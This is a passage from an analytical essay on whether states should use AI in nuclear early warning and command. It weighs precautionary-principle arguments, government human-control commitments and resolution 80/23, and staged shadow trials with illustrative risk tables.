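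People can get around the consistency test by writing the rule to suit their conclusion. Someone who opposes AI could define the harm as "a mistaken launch caused by a neural network". Refusing the fusion model would then pass easily, because a mistake by an officer or an ordinary computer would not count. A supporter could define the harm as "a missed attack" and get the opposite result. The state can prevent this by defining the harm as nuclear war, whatever the cause. But then both options could lead to the same harm, and proportionality can distinguish them only by how plausible each route to war is, which nobody can judge with confidence for the fusion model.

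### Peterson's argument for incoherence

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) claims that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that might have fatal outcomes. He bases this claim on two proofs, which Stewart (2025) explains and extends in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

The first proof concerns the rule that we should choose the option less likely to be fatal, and treat options as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two versions of the fusion model have the same chance of causing a mistaken launch, but in years without a launch, one usually raises many minor false alarms and the other few. Under the rule, the versions are equally good. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible. This contradicts the rule, because it makes the version with fewer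 false alarms better.

A defender can answer the first proof by using lesser harms to break ties, but this does not work against the second, because the rule it uses has no clause about ties. The rule only rejects an option that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to be fatal, when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. Peterson combines it with the assumption that people will accept some extra chance of a fatal outcome in return for a large enough improvement in the other outcomes. Stewart shows that even one case in which someone may accept the substantially more dangerous option is enough to contradict the rule. His version does not require numerical probabilities or a complete ranking of the outcomes, so appealing to deep uncertainty does not avoid the conflict.

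Boyer-Kassem (2017) argues in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that Peterson has not proved the principle incoherent. According to Stewart, one of Boyer-Kassem's objections is that Peterson assumes people can compare fatal outcomes with ordinary ones. Steel objects that it would be arbitrary to say what increase in one chance exactly offsets an increase in another. Stewart replies that the contradiction remains even without exact offsets or general comparability.

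The proofs show that nobody can hold this version of the principle and also accept significant catastrophic risks in exchange for ordinary benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves similar results and notes that readers will interpret them differently, depending on what they think rationality requires. A reader who thinks a rational person must accept some such trades will conclude that the principle is irrational, while another might keep the principle and refuse the trades.

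It seems reasonable for a state to decide never to accept a substantially higher chance of mistaken launch in order to save money, and many people would think better of it for that. This would not help much in deciding whether to use the fusion model, because the model's main promised benefit is a lower chance of war. Under Peterson's second rule, the state should avoid the option that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal, but it doesn't know which option that is.

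Peterson does see a use for the principle as guidance about what to believe. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes two parts of his proposal, which are to prefer false positives to false negatives and to consider the views of all experts. A preference for false positives makes sense when the state is judging whether a model is dangerous, since a mistake might mean losing a useful tool. The same preference could be disastrous if engineers built it into the warning software, because wrongly concluding that an attack is under way could lead to millions of deaths.

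### Which disasters count

Supporters of the precautionary principle require that a catastrophe be plausible, not merely possible, before the principle applies. Otherwise, anyone could block anything by inventing a disaster. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that scholars of the principle seem to agree on this requirement, whatever else they disagree about. One of them, Henry Shue, calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement".

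A threat can be plausible even when nobody knows how probable it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by scientific arguments, such as precedents, analogies and coherence with what people already know. By that standard, the threat of a warning model mistaking an unfamiliar object for a missile is clearly plausible, because the Thule radar made the same error. The surprise attack that worries Lowther and McGiffin is also plausible, since submarines have been able to fire missiles from near Washington for decades. A maintenance program launching a missile would not be plausible if the program had no connection to the launch system.

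Hopster adds that the principle should require less evidence for worse harms, but only once a threat has passed the plausibility test. The severity of an imagined disaster therefore cannot make up for having no evidence.

Some critics see a contradiction in calling a threat realistic while claiming to know nothing about its probability. Hopster agrees that realistic threats come with some evidence, which could in principle support a rough probability. He therefore reads Gardiner's first condition as applying when probabilities are unclear, not only when they are absent. The fusion model fits this reading because the state has test results and records of past alarms but cannot derive a reliable probability from them.

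J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raised a harder puzzle about unreliable figures. Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, and officials think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the study is sound. If they multiply the two, they get 1 in 1,000, so they take less precaution the less they trust the study. Carter and Peterson think doubt should make people more cautious. Hopster answers that multiplying is correct if the study concerns a fixed outcome that is the realistic worst case, and that doubt justifies more caution only when the outcome could be worse than the study describes.

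This answer works for a study that warns of danger but not for one that claims a system is safe, because a flawed study may have underestimated the probability even if the outcome could not be worse. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers calculate the fusion model's yearly chance of causing a mistaken launch as 1 in 10,000,000, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they left out something important, in which case the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the engineers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Officials should therefore ask how the calculation could be wrong before they ask for a more precise figure.

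The plausibility requirement excludes fantasies, but it does not resolve Sunstein's objection, because both sides in the dispute over the fusion model can describe plausible disasters. It also cannot help with a specific danger that nobody has thought of, as was the case with the moon before the Thule alarm. The state can include a general category such as "inputs unlike the training data", which has many precedents, but it can say little about how likely such inputs are.

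### The earlier dispute over deterrence

Philosophers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they debated whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons. Keeping them might lead to a full nuclear war, and giving them up might lead to Soviet domination or a one-sided attack. Nobody had reliable probabilities for any of these outcomes.

Gregory Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle in *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980). It applies when every option could end in disaster and people cannot put reliable numbers on the probabilities or on how bad the disasters are. If the disasters are roughly comparable and people can tell which option is less likely to end in one, they should choose it. Maximin would favour disarmament, since a full nuclear war is the worst outcome. Kavka thought that Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence,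 so his principle favoured keeping the weapons.

Douglas Lackey reached the opposite conclusion in *Missiles and Morals* (1982) by comparing expected harm. He argued that a full nuclear war would kill so many people that even a fairly small chance of it outweighed the dangers of unilateral nuclear disarmament. Suppose disarmament carries a 20 percent chance of domination and deterrence a 5 percent chance of nuclear war. Kavka's principle favours deterrence because its disaster is less likely, but comparing expected harm favours disarmament if war is more than four times as bad as domination. The dispute therefore depends on whether the two disasters are comparable, as well as on their probabilities.

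For the fusion model this part of the dispute disappears, because both options risk the same kind of disaster, nuclear war. If the wars would be about equally destructive, Kavka and Lackey would both recommend the option with the lower chance of war. The state would need to know which option was safer, though not the exact probabilities, and its officials disagree about which one is. They may still be able to rank particular designs. For example, a model that replaces the officers' separate displays is almost certainly more dangerous than the same model used alongside them, unless the extra displays cause serious confusion or delay.

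In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that deterrence was a gamble on unknown odds, and that policymakers should reason about what was possible rather than what was probable. If one side gave up its nuclear weapons, a war in which both sides used them would become impossible. A defender of deterrence can answer that a one-sided attack would remain possible and might become more likely.

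Goodin's approach works when a choice removes the worst possibility. A state can prevent software from launching missiles without a human decision by giving it no means of launching them, although the state has to make sure that no connection exists. Refusing the fusion model prevents that model from misleading an officer, but a false alarm could still lead to a mistaken launch.

### What the principle settles for the three uses

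A state whose forces could survive a first strike should not build a system that launches on warning without a human decision. It can justify this both by Gardiner's conditions and by a rule that passes Steel's consistency test, without estimating any probabilities. The precautionary principle gives a less clear answer to a state that fears losing all its forces. Even that state should first consider other ways to protect against this, such as mobile launchers, backup communications or sealed orders, which do not create a new way for a false alarm to start a war.

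**Early-warning fusion.** Under the precautionary principle, supporters of the fusion model cannot dismiss a plausible danger just because it is unproven, and opponents cannot demand proof of safety that the present system could not provide. The principle does not decide whether the state should adopt the model. The state has good reason to put the burden of proof on supporters, as long as the model is judged against the present system and ordinary improvements to it. Whatever else it decides, the state also has good reason to require simple precautions, such as labelling the source of each alarm and never counting two outputs of one model as separate confirmation.

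For predictive maintenance, the state should normally use cost-benefit analysis. Hopster recommends this over precaution when probabilities are well founded, and repair records can supply most of them. Some parts should be an exception, such as the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of weapons. If the model decided when to service these locks, a late repair could contribute to a catastrophe, and such failures may be too rare for the records to be much use. Crews could keep inspecting the locks on a fixed schedule and let the model add inspections but never cancel them.

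## Whether human control is a sufficient standard

Governments have mostly responded to the uncertainty about AI in nuclear command by promising that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. They do not say how much risk of a mistaken launch they would accept. The promise excludes automated launch, which a state with secure forces has good reason to reject anyway. The fusion model only informs the people who decide, and the requirements the promise places on it depend on how a government words it.

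### What governments have promised

In a joint paper submitted to a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, also committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions whenever a president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

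In 2024 a senior American official urged China and Russia to match these declarations, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. On 16 November that year, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A month later Congress passed a defence authorisation act stating that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checking that orders are authentic and requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

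The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

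| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and US paper, August 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Yes, if they are "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for a president's decisions | Yes, if they are "critical" |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
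| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | The execution of a president's decision | Not explicitly |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | Yes |

The biggest difference between the US-China statement and the 2022 paper is the paper's use of the word "informing". A leader who launches because of a false warning has still controlled the decision, so the launch would not break the US-China statement. The 2022 paper also requires people to have had some control over the warning.

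In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that states have not defined which actions people must oversee. Some may equate human control with a human *in* the loop, where the system cannot act until a person approves. Others may accept a human *on* the loop, who supervises the system and can stop it. If an officer hesitates over a missile launch, the second kind of system fires and the first does not.

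States also define nuclear command and control differently. Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. Two governments could therefore both promise human control over "nuclear command, control and communications" but mean different equipment.

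### Why the nuclear states did not support resolution 80/23

Mexico, which proposed the resolution, tried to make it easy to accept. Its delegate said the text created no new mechanism and had no budgetary implications, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

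Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani summarise the reasons in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks outside command systems and to recognise that nuclear states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

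The Western objection describes the text accurately, since it mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in early warning. But the objection is a weak reason to reject the main demand, which allows AI in nuclear command as long as people keep control and oversight. France, Britain and the United States had promised something close to that in 2022. RSIS explains more convincingly that nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding resolution.

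Russia wants the nuclear states to hold a discussion first, but its objection is weaker because the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice.

Some supporters also found fault with the resolution. Switzerland said the resolution did not address what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, and could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear states that "still elected to turn their back". Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

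These reasons are separate from a better-known American complaint, made in the same session, about a "global governance regime" for AI. That complaint concerned a different resolution, on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A vote against 80/23 is not evidence that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, since at least three of the opponents had already promised not to allow that.

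### The record in 2026

The main American change was the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also requires the systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them.

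Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) emphasises the memorandum's testing requirements and an executive order from the same week that lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. The two articles compare the memorandum with different earlier policies. It is less cautious than the Biden administration's policy, which it replaces, but more cautious than the Trump administration's own 2025 policies.

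The memorandum's repeals may matter more for nuclear weapons than its new provisions. It never mentions nuclear weapons, but it rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a 2024 framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a similar rule, but a rival government or an American voter would have no way of knowing. The 2024 defence act still stands because a president cannot repeal it by memorandum, but it contains much less about warning than the framework did.

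The memorandum could also bring more AI into nuclear decisions without anyone deciding to put it there. An intelligence analyst who gets a new language model may use it to summarise reports on a rival's missile forces. If a summary reaches the warning centre during a crisis, it becomes part of the information a leader acts on.

International talks produced little more specific. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports. Resolution 80/23 put the risks of AI in nuclear command on the UN General Assembly's agenda again that autumn. On 19 October India told the First Committee that it supported the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal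 No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This brings India closer to the American and Chinese position, but only on the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At a conference in December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo reported in *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

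### Testing the rule on particular systems

Herbert Lin describes a case in which human control might mean little. Everything from the sensors to the final assessment is automated, and the process ends in a recommendation to a leader who has no other information. The leader can reject the recommendation but has no grounds for doing so. If the software indicates that missiles will land in ten minutes, the leader can only trust it or guess that it is wrong.

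The table shows how three of the commitments apply to Lin's case and four other arrangements. It is based on the plain meaning of the commitments, since no court or inspector interprets them.

| Arrangement | US-China statement | British, French and US paper | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles with no human decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software detects an attack and launches a response that the president chose in peacetime | Disputed | Forbidden if detecting the attack is "critical" | Probably forbidden |
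| A leader receives an automated recommendation and nothing else | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Officers see the fusion model beside their separate displays | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A language model summarises intelligence outside the nuclear command system | Allowed | Covered only if the summary is "critical" | Probably not covered |

The second arrangement is the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The US-China statement does not make clear whether choosing a response in advance counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons, so this mode may or may not satisfy it.

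The last row is John Shanahan's main concern, that AI in neighbouring systems will shape what leaders believe before any warning arrives. A leader who has read AI summaries for a week about a rival preparing to strike will interpret an ambiguous radar track differently. Resolution 80/23 would probably not cover this influence because the software is not part of nuclear command. The 2022 paper might cover it, but only if somebody had already recognised that the summaries were critical.

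If "human control and involvement" meant that a person had to approve every step critical to informing a president, the United States would have to remove automatic safeguards that work. Infrared satellites have recognised missile plumes automatically since the 1970s, and NORAD added automatic checks for corrupted messages after the false alarms of 1980. The 2022 paper makes sense only if people have to be involved at certain points in the process, and it does not identify those points.

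### Whether the promise gives false security

Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human control give a false sense of security. The fusion model's illustrative event tree supports their argument. People remain in control in both versions of the tree, but a mistaken launch is 500 times more likely when everyone relies on one AI display. A rule that only requires humans to decide would allow both designs.

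The experiments on cadets and civilians suggest that automation bias is part of the reason. Su and colleagues describe how it could develop in nuclear command, as operators gradually come to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgement. An outside observer would see no change, because the same officers would still hold the same authority.

Lack of time can also make human control a formality, even when no AI is involved. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. He may have had a political reason to make the danger sound acute. But if the figure is roughly right, a person in that position could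 do almost nothing to check the facts before giving or withholding approval.

Saltini and Pan also claim that the promises make governments complacent, but there is less evidence for this. Complacency would explain why nuclear states have made the promises without discussing how to carry them out, but so would secrecy and rivalry. The promises have given critics something to build on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), credits resolution 80/23 with moving the debate beyond the "baseline notion" of human control, towards how AI could cause escalation earlier in the decision process.

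### The case for a simple rule

The best argument for human control as a standard is that governments can agree on it without agreeing on how large the risks are. To adopt Saltini and Pan's numerical ceiling, the United States and China would need a common method for estimating the risk of accidental launch, and each would have to believe the other's figures. In 2024 they affirmed human control in a single sentence, which they could do even if one thought the risk of automation was tiny and the other thought it was enormous.

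The rule also excludes the gravest use, an automated launch system, which would remove the last point at which somebody could notice that the early-warning radar was tracking the moon. Most governments may not want such a system today, and so may give up nothing by accepting the rule, but Schwartz and Horowitz think a desperate government could be tempted to build one. A promise made beforehand gives officials a reason to object when objecting is hardest, though Su and colleagues warn that governments may change their positions as their priorities change.

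Third, a ban on launch without a human decision will not become obsolete when developers replace one kind of model with another, because it applies equally to programmed rules, neural networks and whatever follows them. A list of approved techniques, by contrast, might need revision every year.

The rule's vagueness probably helped governments accept it. The United States and China both endorsed the narrow wording of 2024, and neither voted for the broader resolution a year later. This is weak evidence, because the American government had changed by then and the resolution was part of a wider dispute about disarmament. Still, fewer nuclear states would probably sign a more demanding promise. It may be better to keep the simple promise between states and have each state set stricter conditions for its own systems.

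A human decision also does not guarantee safety. All the known false alarms happened in systems where people kept the authority to launch, and those people might have judged wrongly. The promise blocks one route to a mistaken launch but barely addresses the others. The state in the example would therefore need further conditions before relying on the promise to approve the fusion model.

### What would make human control real

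*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The White House memorandum offers a partial definition, describing controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This works for software whose mistakes people can see and undo. But in nuclear warning, officers have to correct an error before they see its outcome, so they need another way to find out that the model is wrong.

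**Independent sources of warning.** At least one route from the sensors to the officers, and from the officers to the leader, should bypass the model. The state can test this in a drill by feeding the model a simulated attack while the sensors detect nothing. If nobody in the warning centre can tell that the model is wrong, the officers are in the position of Lin's leader. The state should repeat the test after each upgrade, because a contractor might save money by connecting a display that is meant to be independent to the model's output.

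The state could extend Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule for analysts to every AI output that reaches the warning centre, and record which sources the model used and whether a person checked them. A leader with 6 minutes to decide cannot read all of that, but one sentence could be enough, such as "the satellite and radar alarms both come from the same model". The full record would be for officers and intelligence staff, who can question a source days before a crisis.

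**Time to question the model.** Suppose comparing the separate displays takes 1 minute and calling a radar site takes 90 seconds (all times are illustrative). Officers who keep their full 4 minutes for the assessment can do both and have 90 seconds left to discuss what they found. If they give 3 of those minutes to the leader, they can compare the displays but cannot call anyone. The state could therefore set a minimum time for the assessment and forbid planners from shortening it when the model gets faster. If a rival's missiles would arrive too soon to allow that minimum, the state would have to stop relying on launch on warning.

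The state can also measure whether the officers' judgement adds anything by comparing, in drills, how often they pass on the model's true warnings with how often they pass on its false ones. If they pass on 98 percent of the true warnings and 96 percent of the false ones, a warning that had a 1 percent chance of being real when the model raised it still has about a 1 percent chance when it reaches the leader. If they pass on 98 percent of the true warnings but only 5 percent of the false ones, the chance rises to about 17 percent, and the leader hears far fewer false warnings. The officers have the same formal authority in both cases, but they exercise little control in the first.

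If officers nearly always agree with the model in drills, even when it is wrong, the state has little reason to expect them to be more independent under the pressure of a real crisis. Good results in drills, however, would not prove that human control would hold in a crisis.

The state could publish some of these conditions without revealing how its warning system works. For example, it could announce that two outputs of one model never count as separate confirmation, or that its officers always have a source of warning that does not pass through AI. Resolution 80/23 invites nuclear states to share this kind of information voluntarily. Rivals could not verify the announcement, but the conditions would still protect the state from its own mistakes, even if no other state adopted them.

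## Acting in stages and keeping the choice reversible

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a state decides once, either to deploy the fusion model permanently or never to deploy it. A state can also decide in stages, first trying the model where it can do no harm and committing only after learning more. Whether this works better depends on what the state can learn at each stage and whether it can still reverse its decision.

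### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for planners who have computer models but no forecasts they trust. Planners usually start from a forecast and look for the plan that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe running this analysis "backward", from a proposed plan to the futures in which it would fail. There are four steps:

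1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. They compare the options' weaknesses, then either choose one or revise the options and start again.

In 2007 RAND applied the method to the long-range plan of a Southern California water agency, which had not considered climate change. In nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The researchers varied six factors, but the failures came from a single combination of three: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. The agency could work on that weakness without agreeing on how likely it was, and even constituents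 who doubted climate change came to support the new plan.

The second example is a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that it would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100 percent and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption. The state deciding whether to use AI could make a similar mistake by assuming that no leader would ever launch on a false alarm.

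The method is harder to apply to nuclear warning than to water planning, because analysts have reasonable models of how rain reaches an aquifer but not of how a warning centre behaves in a crisis. As with an event tree, they can test a plan only against possibilities that somebody has thought of.

### Signposts and triggers

Plans are often more robust when they can change. An adaptive plan consists of actions to take now, signposts to monitor, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which the planners will act differently. In the simulations, the water agency checked every five years whether demand was outgrowing supply and took corrective action if the gap passed a threshold. These checks and corrections reduced the number of high-cost futures from nearly 120 to about 30, although the agency's first steps did not change. The agency chose a version with more recycling and storage,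 which failed in 25 futures.

The simulated agency always noticed the gap and responded, but a real one might not. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, point out that adaptive policies work only if someone detects the change and then acts. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* adds the question of who should monitor what, when and for whom.

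In nuclear warning, a mistaken launch would come too late to be a signpost, so the state has to watch for earlier problems. The triggers in this table are illustrative.

| Signpost | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The model's results on simulated attacks and past false alarms | It misreports any case that the present system handled correctly | Return the model to its developers |
| How often officers pass on the model's errors in drills | More than 1 in 20 | Remove the model from their displays |
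| Officers' results in drills without the model | Any lasting fall below the level before the trial | Schedule more shifts without it |
| Flight time of a rival's missiles | Intelligence confirms missiles that arrive in 20 minutes instead of 25 | Decide early on the model and review launch on warning |

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, when development cannot be undone. If the owner will later learn more about the area's value, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because the owner can still act on that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for an owner who cares only about the expected result. A state can therefore have a good reason to delay using AI in nuclear command and control without adopting maximin or a precautionary principle.

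The argument holds only if new information arrives, the state is willing to act on it, and one choice is harder to undo than the other. A state that postpones the fusion model for two years and studies nothing in the meantime gets no benefit of this kind.

### A two-year shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the fusion model would run on live data, but the warning officers would not see its output. Suppose the state plans for ten years and the trial takes the first two. During the trial, the state's losses are those of the present system. If the trial reveals that the model makes confident mistakes in unfamiliar crises, the state keeps the present system. Otherwise it deploys the model for the remaining eight years. The table uses the same three scenarios and invented losses as the earlier table for choosing a decision rule, with losses given as yearly chances of nuclear war per million.

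| Scenario | Deploy at once | Refrain | Trial that always reveals the flaw | Trial that never reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crises | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Unfamiliar crises | 50 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| New missiles | 5 | 45 | 13 | 13 |
| Average with equal weights | 19 | 23.3 | 11.9 | 19.9 |

With new missiles, for example, the state loses 45 a year for two years and 5 a year for eight, which averages 13.

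Running a trial first is much better than deploying at once if the trial always reveals the flaw, and slightly worse if it never does. If the chance of revealing the flaw is *r*, the average loss with a trial is 19.9 − 8*r*, which is below the 19 from deploying at once when *r* is more than about 11 percent. This assumes that the trial never leads to a good model being rejected. If it sometimes did, *r* would have to be higher.

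Both of the officials who disagreed earlier about deploying the model could also support the trial. The official who would deploy it put the probability of unfamiliar crises at 10 percent and would prefer the trial if *r* were above 28 percent. The official who would refrain put that probability at 30 percent and would prefer the trial if *r* were above 36 percent. If they agreed that the trial had a 40 percent chance of revealing the flaw, they could both support it while still disagreeing about the probability of unfamiliar crises.

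The state can also test the options against many sets of probabilities, much as robust decision making does. If each scenario's probability is a multiple of 10 percent, there are 66 combinations. Suppose *r* is 50 percent and an option fails when its expected loss exceeds the best option's by more than 5. Refraining then fails in 37 combinations, deploying at once in 24, and the trial in 13. The trial fails only when either new missiles or unfamiliar crises are at least 60 percent likely and the other is at most 10 percent likely, and a state that knew the probabilities were in that range would have less need for a trial.

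### What a peacetime trial can reveal

An *r* of 50 percent may be far too optimistic, because a peacetime trial does not test the model in a crisis. At the American rates of 1977 to 1983, a two-year trial would include about 286 minor false warnings and one or two that reached senior commanders. That would be enough to expose a model that often failed on minor warnings. But even a perfect record on all 286 would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100, and only for minor warnings.

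At Barrett and colleagues' rate of one U.S.-Russian crisis every 50 years, the chance of a crisis starting during a two-year trial is about 4 percent. If the model's flaw appeared only in a crisis, *r* could be no higher than about 4 percent, and with equal weights the state would do better to deploy at once. Doubling the trial to four years would raise the chance to only about 8 percent, and the state would go without the model's benefits for twice as long.

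The state could raise *r* more effectively by changing what the trial tests. It could replay the alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980, and have a team with no ties to the contractor try to deceive the model. Nobody can calculate how much these tests would raise *r*, because they would miss whatever the testers failed to imagine. The state should still have to explain why it thinks *r* is above 11 percent, or above whatever threshold its own estimates produce.

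A shadow trial also cannot test for automation bias, because the officers never see the model's output, so the state would need separate drills for that. It should also decide beforehand what the trial's staff may do during a real alarm. Suppose the officers are about to wake the leader when the staff see that the model puts the chance of attack at 2 percent. Telephoning the warning centre would let an unapproved model influence a nuclear decision, but staying silent may mean withholding the correct answer. A rule against calling is probably safer, because staff who were allowed to call could also do so when the model wrongly reported an attack.

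### Deploying first and turning back later

The loss of 19 for deploying at once assumes that the state keeps the model for all ten years, whatever it learns, but the state could switch the model off. If it deployed the model immediately, always discovered the flaw within two years, and then returned to the present system, its average loss would be 26 in unfamiliar crises and 11 across the three scenarios. The average of 11 is slightly lower than the 11.9 for a trial that always revealed the flaw.

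How serious this challenge to the trial is depends on whether the state could return to the old procedure. If two years of relying on the model had weakened the officers' skills, that procedure would be less safe than before. For example, if its loss in unfamiliar crises had risen from 20 to 30, the average loss from deploying first would be 13.7, which is worse than for the trial. The trial becomes the better choice once the old procedure's loss in those crises exceeds about 23. The state might also discover the flaw through a false alarm in a real crisis, when it could be too late to turn back.

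A state that could keep its old procedure in full working order would have less reason to delay adopting AI, because it could reverse the decision. It would have to pay for two sets of displays and regularly run shifts without the AI, and continue doing both for years after the AI came to seem reliable.

### Reviews by people outside the programme

The officials who run a trial may want it to succeed, so the state also needs a check from people who have no stake in the result. One option is a fail-safe review, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways weapons could be used by mistake, by accident or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that a state can do this without negotiating with anyone.

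The nuclear use of the term goes back at least to 1958. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a U.S. Air Force memorandum from that year about bombers that would take off on an alert but continue to their targets only if they received a specific order. A trial could follow the same principle. If nobody makes a decision by the end date, the model should be switched off, because otherwise it could enter service through inaction.

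According to Berghofer, the United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews. The first, from 1990 to 1992, led the Navy to add coded control devices to its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress required the second in the defence authorisation act for 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, its scope included early-warning systems and the danger of a false warning of attack, so it covered the systems where a fusion model would be used.

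The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed. The first account is probably more reliable, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative worked with Congress on the mandate and Berghofer was making an assumption. Neither gives the findings, so the public cannot tell whether the reviewers considered learned models or whether the government has acted on their advice.

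Even a thorough review from 2024 would not cover models built since. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. She wants new reviews that take AI into account. A state with a fusion model would need such a review before deploying the model and again after any major change to it.

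Periodic reviews examine a whole system, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes assessing each use of AI before it is adopted. Five U.S. defence and nuclear offices would write the assessment framework together, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The chief AI office and the research agency DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for nuclear forces and currently has no members who specialise in AI.

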